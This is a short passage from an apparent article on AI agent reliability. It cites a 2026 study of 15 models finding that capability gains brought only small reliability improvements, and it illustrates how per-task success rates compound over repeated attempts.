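Agents that carry out longer tasks show a similar gap. In February 2026, before the models in the table were released, Rabanser and colleagues published tests of 15 models on two benchmarks. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, whether an agent's failures are predictable, and how severe its errors can be. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. An agent can remain unreliable even after a large gain in average success. If its success rate on every task rises from 50% to 75%, its chance of completing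 a given task eight times in a row rises from 0.4% to only 10%.
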